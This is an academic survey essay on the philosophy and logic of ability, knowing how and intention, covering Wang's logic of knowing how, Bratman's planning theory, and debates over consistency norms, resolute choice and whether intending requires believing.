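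Another reason to keep epistemic ability separate from the meaning of "can" is that ordinary speech often doesn't require it. Duijf and colleagues say that someone who is unsure whether a window is locked lacks the epistemic ability to open it, even if it is unlocked. By that standard Dotty lacks the epistemic ability to open her door, since she doesn't know of any action that will open it. Yet "Dotty can open the door" seems to have no false reading. Schwarz's proviso deals with her case, but there is good reason to leave it out of a logic of guarantees, because a plan that works only if the door is unlocked isn't a guarantee.

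Adding knowledge also doesn't explain what the weaker kind of ability is. In *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz imagines that Bob can press a button on a machine that fires a dart in a seemingly random direction. If the machine's present state determines that the dart would hit the bullseye, Schwarz thinks that Bob can hit it, in the effective sense, by pressing the button. If the direction is genuinely random and Bob never presses the button, Schwarz isn't sure whether Bob can hit it. Bob may know equally little in both cases, so something other than his knowledge must explain the difference.

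## Knowing how and having a plan

If someone reads the combination to Maisy, she gains the epistemic ability to open the safe, and we would also say she now knows how to open it. But know-how can't simply be epistemic ability as stit logic defines it, because much of what people know how to do takes several steps, and some people seem to know how to do things they can no longer do.

### Ability or knowledge of a fact?

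In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts. His main argument is a regress, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* discusses several versions of it. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, one must first consider some fact about how to do it. Considering a fact is also something one can do intelligently or stupidly. To do it intelligently, one would first have to consider another fact, about how to consider the first one, and so on, so nobody could ever begin.

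Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that people act on knowledge without considering it. When you leave a room, you use your knowledge that the door opens if you turn the knob and push, but you don't need to think about this. If he is right, the regress refutes only the idea that intelligent action needs a prior act of thinking.

Philosophers usually read Ryle as holding that know-how is a kind of ability, although Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that Ryle was mainly interested in explaining action. But ability isn't enough for know-how. Katherine Hawley imagines a woman who tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but she always taps her cigarette packet without noticing, and he can't stand the tapping. She annoys him whenever she tries to, but she doesn't know how to annoy him.

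In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Williamson propose that know-how is knowledge of a fact after all:

S knows how to do A if and only if, for some way w, S knows that w is a way for S to do A.

This fits how we understand similar sentences. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if there is some place where Mary knows she can find one. The definition also gives the right result for Maisy before she hears the combination, since there is no number that she knows to be a way for her to open the safe.

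However, the definition seems too easy to satisfy. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and correctly tells me, "That is a way in which you could swim too." I now know that this is a way for me to swim, but I would still sink. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that I must think of the way under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics have found this obscure, or have suspected that it just means thinking of the way as someone who knows how would. Carlotta Pavese clarifies the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest steps that the system can already execute. But someone who represents a task like this has the ability to perform it, and Stanley and Williamson wanted to allow know-how without ability.

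### The injured pianist

They based this on cases like that of the retired ski instructor. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, argues that such cases can be correctly described in two ways. Suppose Rachmaninov permanently injures a finger and can no longer play his Third Piano Concerto, though he remembers perfectly how he used to play it. It seems true that he knows how to play it. But if he is deciding on the programme for a tour next month, it seems right to say that he knows how to play his preludes but not the concerto. If he later works out how to play the concerto without that finger, we could say that he has relearned how to play it, which would make no sense if he had known how all along.

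Boylan traces the two readings to an unspoken "can" in the phrase "how to". On this view, S knows how to do A if, for some B, S knows that she can do A by doing B. This "can" may be read with all the actual facts held fixed or with some of them set aside. Phrases like "where to" have the same two readings. If a stranger asks you at midnight where to buy a newspaper, and every shop you know of is shut, you can truthfully say either that you don't know or that you do know but the shops are shut. Know-how implies ability when all the facts are held fixed, but when some are set aside, it implies only that one could have done the thing if circumstances had been different.

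The usual reply about the ski instructor was that she keeps a general ability, since she would succeed in suitable circumstances. Boylan answers with the case of Frederica, a gymnast who invents a new move on the beam while taking a drug that makes her exceptionally strong, and then gives up the drug. She still knows how to perform the move, but she can't perform it in her normal circumstances. If taking the drug counted as a suitable circumstance, almost anyone would have almost any general ability.

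*Knowing how and being able* (2024) defends the opposite conclusion, that everyone in this debate should accept that know-how implies ability. Boylan's proposal has the advantage of explaining why both sides find their own examples convincing, whereas a theory with only one reading has to explain away either the pianist's memory or his relearning.

### One sequence for every starting point

In *A Logic of Knowing How*, Yanjing Wang (2015) uses the formula Kh(p, q) to mean that the agent knows how to bring about q given p. The formula includes p, the condition under which the agent would act, because a chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to make a cake. Wang also requires that the agent be guaranteed to bring about q, because someone who wins a lottery doesn't know how to win lotteries.

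A model consists of states and of arrows between them, each labelled with an action. The arrows represent what the agent knows about the effects of her actions. If she can't control the result of an action, several arrows with the same label leave the same state. The definition is then:

Kh(p, q) is true if and only if some sequence of actions is strongly executable at every state where p is true and, when started from any of those states, always ends in a state where q is true.

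A sequence of actions is *strongly executable* at a state if the agent can perform each action in turn, however the earlier ones turn out. Suppose a traveller plans to take a bus to the harbour and then a ferry, but the bus sometimes arrives after the last ferry has left. She can carry out this plan if the bus arrives in time, but it isn't strongly executable.

For a fuller example, imagine a robot in a corridor with four cells, numbered from left to right. It has a map but no sensors, and it doesn't know which cell it is in. It can move one cell to the left or right, and if it bumps into a wall it stays where it is. Three moves to the right take it to cell 4 from anywhere, and one further move to the left takes it to cell 3:

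| Starting cell | After one move right | After two | After three | After a further move left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

So the robot knows how to reach cell 4 and how to reach cell 3, although it never finds out where it started. Two moves to the right would not be enough to guarantee reaching cell 4, since a robot that started in cell 1 would end in cell 3.

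Each starting point has a shorter route to cell 3: two moves right from cell 1, one move right from cell 2, and one move left from cell 4. But the robot doesn't know which of these sequences it needs, so the definition requires a single sequence that works from every starting point. Wang compares the robot to a doctor who has two treatments for a symptom, each of which works for only one possible cause. She could cure the patient if she knew the cause, but she doesn't know how to cure him given only the symptom.

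Wang's most important axiom is that know-how is *compositional*:

(Kh(p, r) ∧ Kh(r, q)) → Kh(p, q)

If one sequence always leads from p to r, and another always leads from r to q, the agent can get from p to q by performing one after the other. The robot knows how to get from an unknown cell to cell 4, and from cell 4 to cell 3, so it knows how to get from an unknown cell to cell 3. But knowing how to achieve each of two goals doesn't imply knowing how to achieve both together, since the robot can't be in cells 3 and 4 at once.

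What the robot knows how to do in the corridor depends on strong executability. Suppose that the robot can't attempt a move towards an adjacent wall. Then it can't move right in cell 4 or left in cell 1, so no sequence of moves can begin from every cell, and the robot no longer knows how to reach any particular cell. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2023) describes two variants of Wang's logic that relax the requirement. One allows a plan to break off early, as long as the goal is true wherever it breaks off. Three moves to the right are then a good plan for reaching cell 4, but there is no good plan for reaching cell 3. The other variant allows the agent to skip actions, so both of the robot's original plans work again if it skips the moves it can't make.

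Whether Kh(p, q) is true doesn't depend on the state the agent is actually in. The retired ski instructor may therefore know how to get down the slope given healthy knees, even though her knees are not healthy. This is close to the reading on which Boylan sets some facts aside. Wang also suggests a local version, which requires the agent to know that p holds. The instructor doesn't know how to get down the slope in this sense, because she knows her knees are not healthy.

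Wang acknowledges two odd consequences. The empty sequence counts as a plan, so people count as knowing how to digest food by doing nothing. We can avoid this by requiring that p not already guarantee q, much as the deliberative stit excludes whatever is settled. The other consequence, which is harder to avoid, is that an agent knows how to reach the goal if some sequence on her map works, whether or not she has found it. Anyone who can see a scrambled Rubik's cube and knows what each turn does would therefore know how to solve it.

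### Constraints, tests and similar plans

Wang's definition considers only where a plan starts and ends. But people often care about what happens in between, for example if they want to get rich without breaking the law. *Achieving while maintaining* (Li and Wang 2016) adds a third condition, which must be true at every intermediate state. Suppose the robot has to reach cell 3 without passing through cell 4. It still knows how to, because it can move left three times and then right twice. If it also has to avoid passing through or waiting in cell 1, it doesn't know how to, because any first move would leave it against a wall from one of the possible starting points.

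In the composition axiom, Li and Wang also need to require that the state where two plans join satisfies the constraint on intermediate states. Suppose a robot can get from cell 2 to cell 3 in one move, and from cell 3 to cell 4 in another. Each move satisfies the constraint "stay out of cell 3 on the way" because it has no intermediate state, but the two moves together pass through cell 3.

Wang's plans are also fixed in advance, so an agent can't use what she learns along the way. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a doctor whose patient is in pain and may have an allergy. If he doesn't have it, pills will cure the pain and surgery isn't an option. If he does have it, surgery will cure the pain but pills may not. No fixed sequence works for both cases, but the doctor knows how to cure the pain if she can test for the allergy first and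 choose the treatment based on the result.

Fervari and colleagues replace sequences of actions with strategies, which assign an action to what the agent knows at each stage. An agent knows how to achieve a goal if she has a strategy that is sure to end after finitely many steps with the goal true. If our robot could feel a bump, it could reach the right-hand end of any finite corridor by moving right until it felt one. Without the sensor, no fixed number of moves would be enough for every corridor.

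Under these strategies, each move depends only on what the agent currently knows. If a model represents the robot without sensors as never able to tell the cells apart, every strategy that starts with a move to the right will keep it moving right forever. To recover the plan of three moves, we have to include the robot's past moves in the states, so that the number of cells it considers possible falls from four to one as it moves.

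The laws of know-how depend little on the kind of plan involved. *Tableaux for the Logic of Strategically Knowing How* (Li 2023) reports a comparison of ten kinds, from single actions to plans that depend on the agent's knowledge. All ten give the same logic, except that knowledge-dependent plans need one extra axiom if models have to be finite. So a robot with a bump sensor may know how to reach more places than one without, but much the same principles hold for both.

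Areces and colleagues consider an agent who has a good plan but can't tell it from a bad one. They imagine a baker who can beat, fold, whip and otherwise mix, but doesn't realise that these methods sometimes give different results. She will sometimes choose the right method, but she doesn't know how to bake the cake. On their definition, an agent knows how to achieve a goal only if she has a set of plans that she can't tell apart and that all work. Suppose our robot can't tell plans apart if they differ only in how many times in a row they repeat a move. Any plan is then indistinguishable from one that never makes the same move twice in a row, and from cell 1 such a plan never gets past cell 2. So the robot doesn't know how to reach cell 4.

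An agent may also be unaware of some plans, and those don't count. This helps with the Rubik's cube, since we can leave out sequences that have never occurred to her. It also means giving up the composition axiom, because someone may know how to make pastry, and how to make a tart from pastry, without having thought of combining the two.

### Know-how in groups

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, extend know-how to groups. In earlier logics, either each agent followed a plan of her own actions, or a group performed a single joint action. Liu and Wang allow a group to follow a plan with several steps, using three kinds of action:

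- Some actions belong only to the group, such as two people moving a heavy couch around a corner.
- Others belong to a member or a smaller group. One mathematician may know how to prove a lemma, and another how to prove a theorem from it. Together they know how to prove the theorem.
- Others combine separate actions. If two doctors give independent treatments for two illnesses, the result is one that both treatments allow.

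The group can also draw on everything its members know between them. Suppose a patient has two illnesses and two doctors have each diagnosed a different one. The right treatment for either illness depends on whether the patient has the other, so neither doctor knows how to cure even the illness she has diagnosed. But together they have enough information to choose both treatments. The doctors have this *distributed* know-how even if they have never met. Whether they cure the patient depends on whether they talk to each other, as with the gang of robbers.

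In Pauly's Coalition Logic, separate groups can always combine their powers over a single step. This principle fails for plans with several steps, because one group's actions may take the other to a state that its plan didn't allow for.

### Recipes and adopted plans

The plans in all these logics are recipes. Martha Pollack, a computer scientist, distinguished plans in this sense from plans as states of mind, which involve the agent's beliefs and intentions. A toxicologist may know how to poison her neighbour but have no plan to do so, because she hasn't adopted the recipe.

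Maisy is in the opposite position when she hasn't noticed the weld. She has adopted a plan, but it is no longer a recipe for opening the safe. Such a plan can't make Kh(p, q) true, because Kh(p, q) requires a sequence that succeeds.

Adopted plans are often partial. Suppose Ann has decided to visit her sister on an island this summer but doesn't yet know how to get there. The logic of Fervari and colleagues can represent some cases like this. In their logic, if you know how to reach a point where you will know how to achieve a goal, you already know how to achieve it. So if Ann can look up the ferries and is certain to find one she can take, she already knows how to get to the island in this sense. But perhaps the ferries are full or no longer running. Then she doesn't know how to get there, but she can still have a plan to go, and can reasonably start by asking her sister.

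The logics also leave out a lot of what interested Ryle. An action is just a label on an arrow, so a model doesn't explain how anyone performs it. Wang intends the logic for goals such as proving a theorem or baking a cake, and doesn't consider activities like swimming typical. If we draw an arrow labelled "swim to the other side", we have already assumed that the agent knows how to swim. Like stit ability, know-how in these logics requires a guarantee of success. If the robot's wheels might slip on any move, no number of moves to the right is certain to bring it to cell 4.

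These logics also do not represent an agent's commitment to one recipe over another. The robot has at least two recipes for reaching cell 3, one starting with three moves right and the other with three moves left. Suppose it starts in cell 1 and switches to the beginning of the other recipe after every move. It will go back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, even though it always knows how to reach cell 3.

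## What an intention adds to a desire

The robot that keeps switching recipes has a goal, a map and two recipes that are sure to work, but it fails because it never settles on one of them. A person in its position would normally form an intention. Since the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman has developed a theory of planning in which an intention is a distinct state of mind, not a mixture of desire and belief.

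Davidson's early work suggested that intention was not a distinct state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that mentioning the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the act in terms of the person's reasons. If a man raises his arm with the intention of hailing a cab, he wants a cab and believes that raising his arm will get him one. One could treat intentions for the future the same way, so that intending to fly home on Sunday is some combination of wanting to and believing that one will. Bratman starts instead with intentions for the future and asks what difference they make to the people who have them.

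### Settling the matter

*An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* quotes a passage from 1990 in which Bratman wants to play basketball this afternoon. The desire is "merely a potential influencer" of what he will do, because it has to compete with his other desires. Once he intends to play, the matter is settled, and he normally stops weighing the pros and cons. When the afternoon comes, he normally simply plays.

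Bratman lists three differences between intentions and ordinary desires: intentions control conduct, have inertia, and serve as inputs into further reasoning, as when he works out which bus to take to the game. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that pairs of desires and beliefs can explain all three. A strong enough desire controls conduct, and it may last all day.

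Ties are harder to explain in this way. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that people sometimes settle in advance on one of several options they find equally attractive. Suppose Ann wants to play basketball, and her desires and beliefs favour neither the court to the north nor the one to the south. Some quirk might send her one way when she leaves the house, but a friend who wants to join her needs to know now. So she decides on the north court, tells her friend and looks up the bus. She still likes the two courts equally, so something else must explain what she is doing.

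If deciding only made her want the north court slightly more, a slightly better floor at the south court would be enough to change her mind, but people who have made a decision are not usually so easy to move. The suggestion that she has gained a belief that she will go north is harder to dismiss.

### A Sunday plan

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for deciding in advance what to do, rather than waiting until the time comes and doing whatever seems best. Deliberation takes time, and people often have too little time when they need to act. They also need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities.

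In Bratman's example, he is staying at a hotel and intends to meet an old friend on Sunday afternoon and fly home to San Francisco that evening. His plan is partial because it doesn't yet include when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport. It is also hierarchical because some intentions serve others. If he later decides to take a cab, that intention will serve his intention to fly home. He could take a bus instead and keep the flight, but if he gave up the flight, he would have no use for the cab.

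An agent who intends to fly has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. That makes the price of a cab relevant to his deliberation, but not the museum's opening time. He could take an afternoon limousine, but then he couldn't meet his friend as planned, so he rules it out before comparing it with anything else. He could still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs his desires only to choose between these, setting speed and convenience against cost. Suppose he decides to take a cab at six. He now has to make sure that he has the fare, and he can't agree to a long dinner with his friend. When he sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to find a cab.

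In this reasoning, the agent never weighs his intention to fly home against speed or cost. Bratman calls the intention a *framework reason* because it shapes which options the agent considers, while his desires and beliefs supply the reasons for choosing among them. If intentions were ordinary reasons, people could create reasons for foolish acts just by deciding on them. Someone who decided on a whim to walk to the airport in the rain would thereby gain a reason to do it. Philosophers call this problem *bootstrapping*.

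### The norms of planning

Plans can do this only if they meet certain demands, which Bratman regards as norms of rationality. A person's intentions are *weakly consistent* if they fit into a plan that contains no contradiction. They are *strongly consistent* if she could carry out the whole plan given that her beliefs are true. Bratman can reasonably want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, even if he knows that he doesn't have time for both. But it would be irrational to intend both. Those intentions would be weakly consistent, because doing both in one day involves no contradiction, but not strongly consistent, because he believes that there isn't time.

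Separate intentions must also be combinable into one plan, a demand philosophers call *agglomeration*. Checking them in pairs isn't enough. If Ann has two hours before the shops close and intends to run three errands that take an hour each, she has time for any two but not all three.

*Means-end coherence* concerns the gaps in a plan. Brunero's formulation in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* is, in effect, that it is irrational to intend an end, believe that one will achieve it only if one intends a certain means, and not intend that means. Suppose a traveller intends to go to New York this afternoon and believes he will get there only if he intends to buy a plane ticket. He can satisfy the norm by intending to buy a ticket, giving up the trip, or ceasing to believe that he needs the ticket, and the norm doesn't favour any of these. The norm also doesn't require him to intend the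 side effects he foresees. Bratman adds that a plan needs only as much detail as one believes it requires now, so a person can intend in January to fly in June without having thought about how to get to the airport.

The norm of *stability* is that plans should resist reconsideration over time to a reasonable degree, because nobody can rely on a plan that its owner keeps reconsidering.

None of these norms applies to desires. People often want things they can't have together, or want an end without wanting the means, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. In the lecture series *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, Bratman (2016) asked why plans should be different.

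### Do the norms come from belief?

Cognitivists hold that norms on intention derive from norms on belief. Suppose that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, a claim Brunero calls the Strong Belief Thesis. If this afternoon Ann intends to travel to New York and also intends to travel to San Francisco this afternoon, she believes she will do both. If she also believes she can't, her beliefs are inconsistent, which everyone agrees is irrational.

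It is more complicated to derive means-end coherence. On the Strong Belief Thesis, the traveller who doesn't intend to buy a ticket believes two things:

1. I will travel to New York this afternoon.
2. I will travel to New York this afternoon only if I intend to buy a ticket.

Rationality requires the traveller either to conclude that he intends to buy a ticket or to give up one of his two premises, that he will travel and that he will travel only if he intends to buy a ticket. If he gives up the first, he no longer intends to travel, and if he gives up the second, he no longer thinks he is neglecting a necessary means. Either change makes him coherent again. But if he draws the conclusion, he has only come to believe that he intends to buy a ticket, and he might be wrong. The cognitivist therefore has to show that it would be irrational for the traveller to be wrong about his own intentions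 here.

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, go further and hold that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of one's practical reasoning, that one will do it. If so, the belief that she will go to the north court is what Ann gains by deciding on it.

David Velleman, another cognitivist, observes that "I am going to do it, but I don't believe that I will" sounds absurd. We would expect this if intending involved believing. Brunero replies that someone facing a difficult putt wouldn't naturally say "I am going to make it". She would say she was going to try, and could add without absurdity that she didn't believe she would make it.

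The Strong Belief Thesis also faces apparent counterexamples. Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but has no view about whether he will, because he knows that he tends to ride on "autopilot". Brunero adds a man who intends to lift a heavy log that has fallen on his porch but has no view about whether he will manage it. Gilbert Harman suggests that people in such cases intend only to try.

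Brunero argues that this saves the thesis but undermines the cognitivist's explanation of means-end incoherence. Suppose the man believes that he will lift the log only if he bends his knees, and he doesn't intend to bend them. He is clearly means-end incoherent. But he doesn't need to bend his knees to *try* to lift the log. The last time he kept them straight, he tried and failed. If he intends only to try, he isn't neglecting any means that he thinks necessary, so the cognitivist can't explain why he is incoherent. Velleman suggests instead that "intend" has two senses, and that the man has lifting the log as a goal but isn't planning on it. This doesn't help either, because having a goal and neglecting the means to it is just as incoherent.

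R. Jay Wallace and others rely on a weaker connection between intention and belief. Brunero thinks the best theory of this kind might show that everyone who is means-end incoherent also has incoherent beliefs. It still wouldn't show that those beliefs explain what is wrong with means-end incoherence, partly because norms on belief give the wrong results about how to correct it. Beliefs should follow the evidence, so if the traveller has excellent evidence that he will never get round to buying a ticket, these norms seem to favour giving up his belief that he will go. But he could just as rationally buy the ticket.

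### Are there any such norms?

Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny doubt that there are separate norms of coherence and consistency. On their view, there are only reasons for and against particular acts and attitudes. If the traveller has good reason to go to New York, he has good reason to buy a ticket, and he overlooks that reason if he doesn't intend to buy one. If he has no good reason to go, he should drop the trip, and buying a ticket would only waste money. If his employer has already bought him a ticket, there may be nothing wrong with his not intending to buy one. In each case, we can say what he ought to do without asking whether his attitudes fit together.

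Kolodny treats consistency similarly. If someone has two intentions that she can't carry out together, there is usually good reason to drop at least one of them. The clash is a sign that she has made a mistake, but it isn't a further mistake. Bratman (2017) notes in *Rational Planning Agency* that Kolodny suspects anyone who values coherence for its own sake cares only about "psychic tidiness".

The tie between the two courts is a difficult case for this view. Ann has sufficient reason to go north at three and sufficient reason to go south at three, so neither intention alone goes against her reasons. Yet something would have gone wrong if she formed both and asked one friend to meet her in the north and another in the south. A sceptic can reply that she had an ordinary reason not to do this, since one friend would wait for nothing. She did, but only because she and her friends rely on her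 plans, and people rely on most of the plans they make, so this reply brings the sceptic close to Bratman's own view.

### Planning and self-governance

Bratman's original answer was pragmatic. People with limited time and a need to coordinate do better if they plan, and planning works only if their plans are mostly consistent, coherent and stable. This is a good reason to make a habit of following the norms, but it doesn't explain why someone should follow them on an occasion when breaking them would do no harm.

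Bratman now thinks the pragmatic answer needs to be supplemented by the value of governing one's own life. A planning agent's position on a practical question depends largely on what she plans to do. If Ann intends to go north and also intends to go south, she has no clear position, so she isn't governing herself in this matter. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman argues that people therefore normally have a reason to conform to the norms in the particular case. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) extends the idea to self-governance across time, where partial plans connect what a person does now with what she does later. Bratman thinks this supports a modest bias towards keeping existing plans.

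But incoherence and a lack of self-governance don't always go together. The traveller may be wholeheartedly set on New York and still not intend to buy the ticket he thinks he needs, yet it would be clear where he stands. Conversely, a man torn about whether to emigrate has no clear position, but he doesn't seem irrational in the way he would if he intended both to leave and to stay. Harry Frankfurt, however, regarded ambivalence as a disease of the will. If he was right, only the traveller is a problem for Bratman.

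In 2018, some logicians working with stit models raised a different objection, that consistency doesn't even help people act on their plans. In their example, Ann has one dollar, intends to get broccoli and also intends to get cauliflower. She can afford either but not both. The shopkeeper offers her a gamble in which she pays the dollar and gets both vegetables or nothing. Her intentions are consistent, because she might win. However, she can be certain of getting a particular vegetable only by buying it outright, so her two intentions support different actions.

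In their other case, Britney can take a gamble that is certain to win her either a doughnut or a cookie, but never both. If she doesn't gamble, she gets nothing. She intends to get the doughnut and she intends to get the cookie. Her intentions are inconsistent, but she can easily act on them, because gambling is the only way to carry out either one. The logicians propose replacing the norm with *practical consistency*, which requires that some available action be at least as good as any other for carrying out each of the agent's intentions. They also prove that this is equivalent to ordinary consistency if each intention can be carried out and is only about which actions the agent performs, with nothing left to chance.

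Britney is a counterexample only if she intends to get the doughnut. Bratman could say that she intends to gamble and hopes for either prize, much as he thinks a video game player can aim at two targets without intending to hit both. The argument also considers only a single choice. If Britney planned her breakfast around the doughnut and her lunch around the cookie, one of those meals would certainly go wrong. The consistency norm is useful because it prevents such failures.

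### When to reconsider

A plan that nobody could change would be as bad as no plan. Bratman discusses a man who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If he comes to believe that he can't get to the theatre, he has to reconsider, because it is irrational to intend what one believes one can't do. If he hears that the play is even better than he thought, he normally doesn't need to reconsider. It is less clear whether he should reconsider if the tickets cost more than he expected but he can still afford them, or if he learns on the way that he could hear a string quartet instead.

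Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given what one now knows. This suggests that once the man learns the price, nothing favours keeping to his decision except the merits of the play. Bratman thinks that this ignores the costs of rethinking. The man may have arranged to meet friends at the theatre or booked a table nearby, and if he reopens one decision he may have to reopen the others. There are three possibilities:

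- Reconsidering wouldn't change his mind.
- It would change his mind, but he would gain less than the reconsideration cost him.
- It would change his mind, and the gain would be worth the cost.

Suppose that, at the new price, the quartet would be worth £10 more to him than the play, but that rethinking the evening would take £15 worth of his time and trouble. He does better to see the play, although he would have chosen the quartet if he had started from scratch.

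People can't work out every time whether to reconsider an intention, since that would use up the time they are trying to save. They mostly rely on habits of responding to some kinds of news and ignoring others. Bratman assesses these habits by their expected long-term effect on how well people satisfy their rational desires. If a habit does well enough, it is reasonable to follow it even when reconsidering would have been worthwhile. Part of the benefit comes from coordination. We are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely cancels, and an author can more easily justify the early sacrifices for a book if she knows she won't abandon it at the first excuse.

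This resembles rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their consequences. J. J. C. Smart objected that if a rule matters only because of its consequences, following it when breaking it would clearly be better is "superstitious rule-worship". To avoid a similar objection, Bratman restricts the role of habits. If someone finds it obvious that reconsidering would be worthwhile, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she has to reconsider.

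### Sticking to a plan that no longer pays

Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that it can be rational to stick to a plan even then. Suppose Ann is moving house on Saturday. Her neighbour Ben will help her, but only if he is convinced that she will mow his lawn on Sunday, and he is an excellent judge of such things. His help would save her ten hours, and mowing would take her two. By Sunday she will already have had the help, so mowing will only cost her time. (We can leave aside her moral duty to keep her word and any effect on her reputation.)

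If Ann is the kind of person who would reconsider on Sunday, Ben can tell, and she gets no help. If she would stick to the plan, she ends up eight hours better off. McClennen calls someone who sticks to a plan in such a case a *resolute chooser*, and thinks Bratman's own theory supports being one, because it counts the benefits of coordination in favour of stable habits and Ann needs to coordinate with her Sunday self. The example McClennen uses, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, has the same structure. In it, a billionaire pays people for intending to drink a toxin, not for drinking it.

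David Gauthier held a similar view. In a passage quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (2002), he says that a commitment is rational if one expects one's life to go better by acting on it than it would have gone without any commitment. Ann's plan passes this test, because without it she would have had no help.

Bratman agrees that coordination has benefits beyond saving time on decisions. But on Sunday Ann can plainly see that she would do better not to mow, and nothing she does then can affect whether Ben helped her on Saturday. If she mows anyway because the habit of sticking to plans is a good one, she is doing what Smart objected to. Bratman suggests that a designer might reasonably build a resolute policy into a machine, but thinks that people who reflect on their reasons would have to justify both the policy and the act to themselves.

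Both positions have uncomfortable consequences. Bratman's theory implies that Ann goes without help because she is rational, while McClennen's implies that it is rational for her to spend two hours on something that can no longer benefit her.

Bratman thinks people should sometimes resist an attractive change of mind. Suppose a pianist plans to drink only one glass of wine at dinner because she is performing afterwards. During dinner, a second glass seems better to her. But she knows that by the end of the evening she would regret it if she drank the second glass and be glad if she refused. With his "No-Regret" condition, Bratman uses this expected regret to explain why she should keep to her plan. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) also appeals to a point of view later than both the decision and the act, but offers a counterexample to Bratman's condition. In Ann's case, the condition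 does not support mowing, because on Sunday evening she would not regret having left the lawn unmowed.

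## Why an agent can want what it cannot intend

Ann wants Ben's help on Saturday, and she would get it if she intended to mow his lawn on Sunday. But if Bratman is right, she can't rationally form that intention, because she can already see that mowing it on Sunday will do her no good. People can want things they can't intend, though, such as to live forever, to be in two places at once, or for tomorrow to be sunny.

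A limit on intention is *conceptual* if nothing would count as having the intention. It is *psychological* if the agent can't get herself to form the intention, and *rational* if she could have it but would be irrational to. As a rough test, if a hypnotist could give the agent the intention without changing her beliefs, the limit isn't conceptual.

| Obstacle | Example | Kind of "cannot" |
|---|---|---|
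| She thinks the outcome is impossible | Maisy knows that someone has welded the safe shut | rational or conceptual (disputed) |
| The outcome isn't up to her | Ann wants sunshine tomorrow | conceptual |
| It conflicts with something else she intends | Ann has accepted two dinner invitations for seven o'clock | rational |
| She sees no reason to do it when the time comes | Ann would have to mow after Ben has already helped | disputed |
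| She can't bring herself to decide on it | Larry can't face a red sweet | psychological |

Larry's case is the simplest. He may have an excellent reason to take a sweet and be sure that he could swallow it. Neither logic nor rationality prevents him from intending to take one, and a good therapist could remove the obstacle without giving him a new reason.

Suppose Ann has seen the forecast, is certain that tomorrow will be sunny, and plans a picnic around it. She wants the sunshine, believes it will come and relies on it, but she doesn't intend it, because it isn't up to her. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez 2020) cites John Broome's definition, on which something is "up to you" if it would fail to happen because you didn't intend it. In Broome's example, you intend to fly to Venice and have to wake at six, but your neighbour's donkey wakes you at six every morning anyway,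 so you don't need to intend to wake then. If the donkey died, you could intend to wake at six and set an alarm, but nobody has a comparable way to bring about sunshine. Whether an agent can intend something depends on what she believes, so someone who thought that a certain dance brought out the sun could intend to bring it out. A hypnotist who wanted Ann to intend the sunshine would have to give her a belief of that kind.

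There is a rational limit on intending to go to both dinners. If Ann has forgotten about Ben's invitation when she accepts Carol's, she may well intend to go to both. Once she notices the clash, she has to give up one of those intentions to be rational.

### Does intending require believing?

In 1971, Paul Grice defended the Strong Belief Thesis, on which intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* (Speaks 2004) recounts one of Grice's examples. A woman says she intends to go to a party tomorrow, and a friend answers that he will see her there. It would be odd for her to reply that she may not go. Speaks points out that the reply would be just as odd if she had said she *believed* she would go. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* mentions a joke that makes a similar point,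 in which a man says his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery.

Bratman reports that, on Grice's full account, an intention consists of willing to do something and believing that one will do it as a result. This would make Maisy's limit conceptual. She believes that she won't open the welded safe, so whatever attitude she has towards opening it isn't an intention.

Donald Davidson's example of a doubtful typist makes trouble for this view. The typist is trying to make ten carbon copies at once, and he is sceptical that he will succeed. If he does succeed, in the way he was trying to and because of his skill, it seems that he makes ten copies intentionally. The example itself is about intentional action. To get a conclusion about intention, we need a principle that connects the two, and the obvious candidate is what Bratman calls the *Simple View*: whoever does A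 intentionally intends to do A. We then have three claims that can't all be true:

1. Whoever intends to do A believes that she will do A.
2. Whoever does A intentionally intends to do A.
3. The typist makes ten copies intentionally but doesn't believe that he will.

The typist's doubts don't settle whether Grice or the Simple View is right. Someone who agrees with Grice can keep the first and third claims and reject the Simple View, while a defender of the Simple View can conclude that the typist intends to make ten copies and that Grice was wrong.

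Bratman rejects the Simple View, but he also doubts Grice's condition, because of cases like the cyclist who intends to stop at the bookshop but knows he may ride past it. Under Bratman's weaker rule, a rational person can intend to do something without having a view about whether she will do it, but not while believing that she won't. If the cyclist believed that he would ride past the shop, he could still intend to stop, but he would be irrational. On this view, Maisy's limit comes from the requirements of rationality rather than from the concept of intention.

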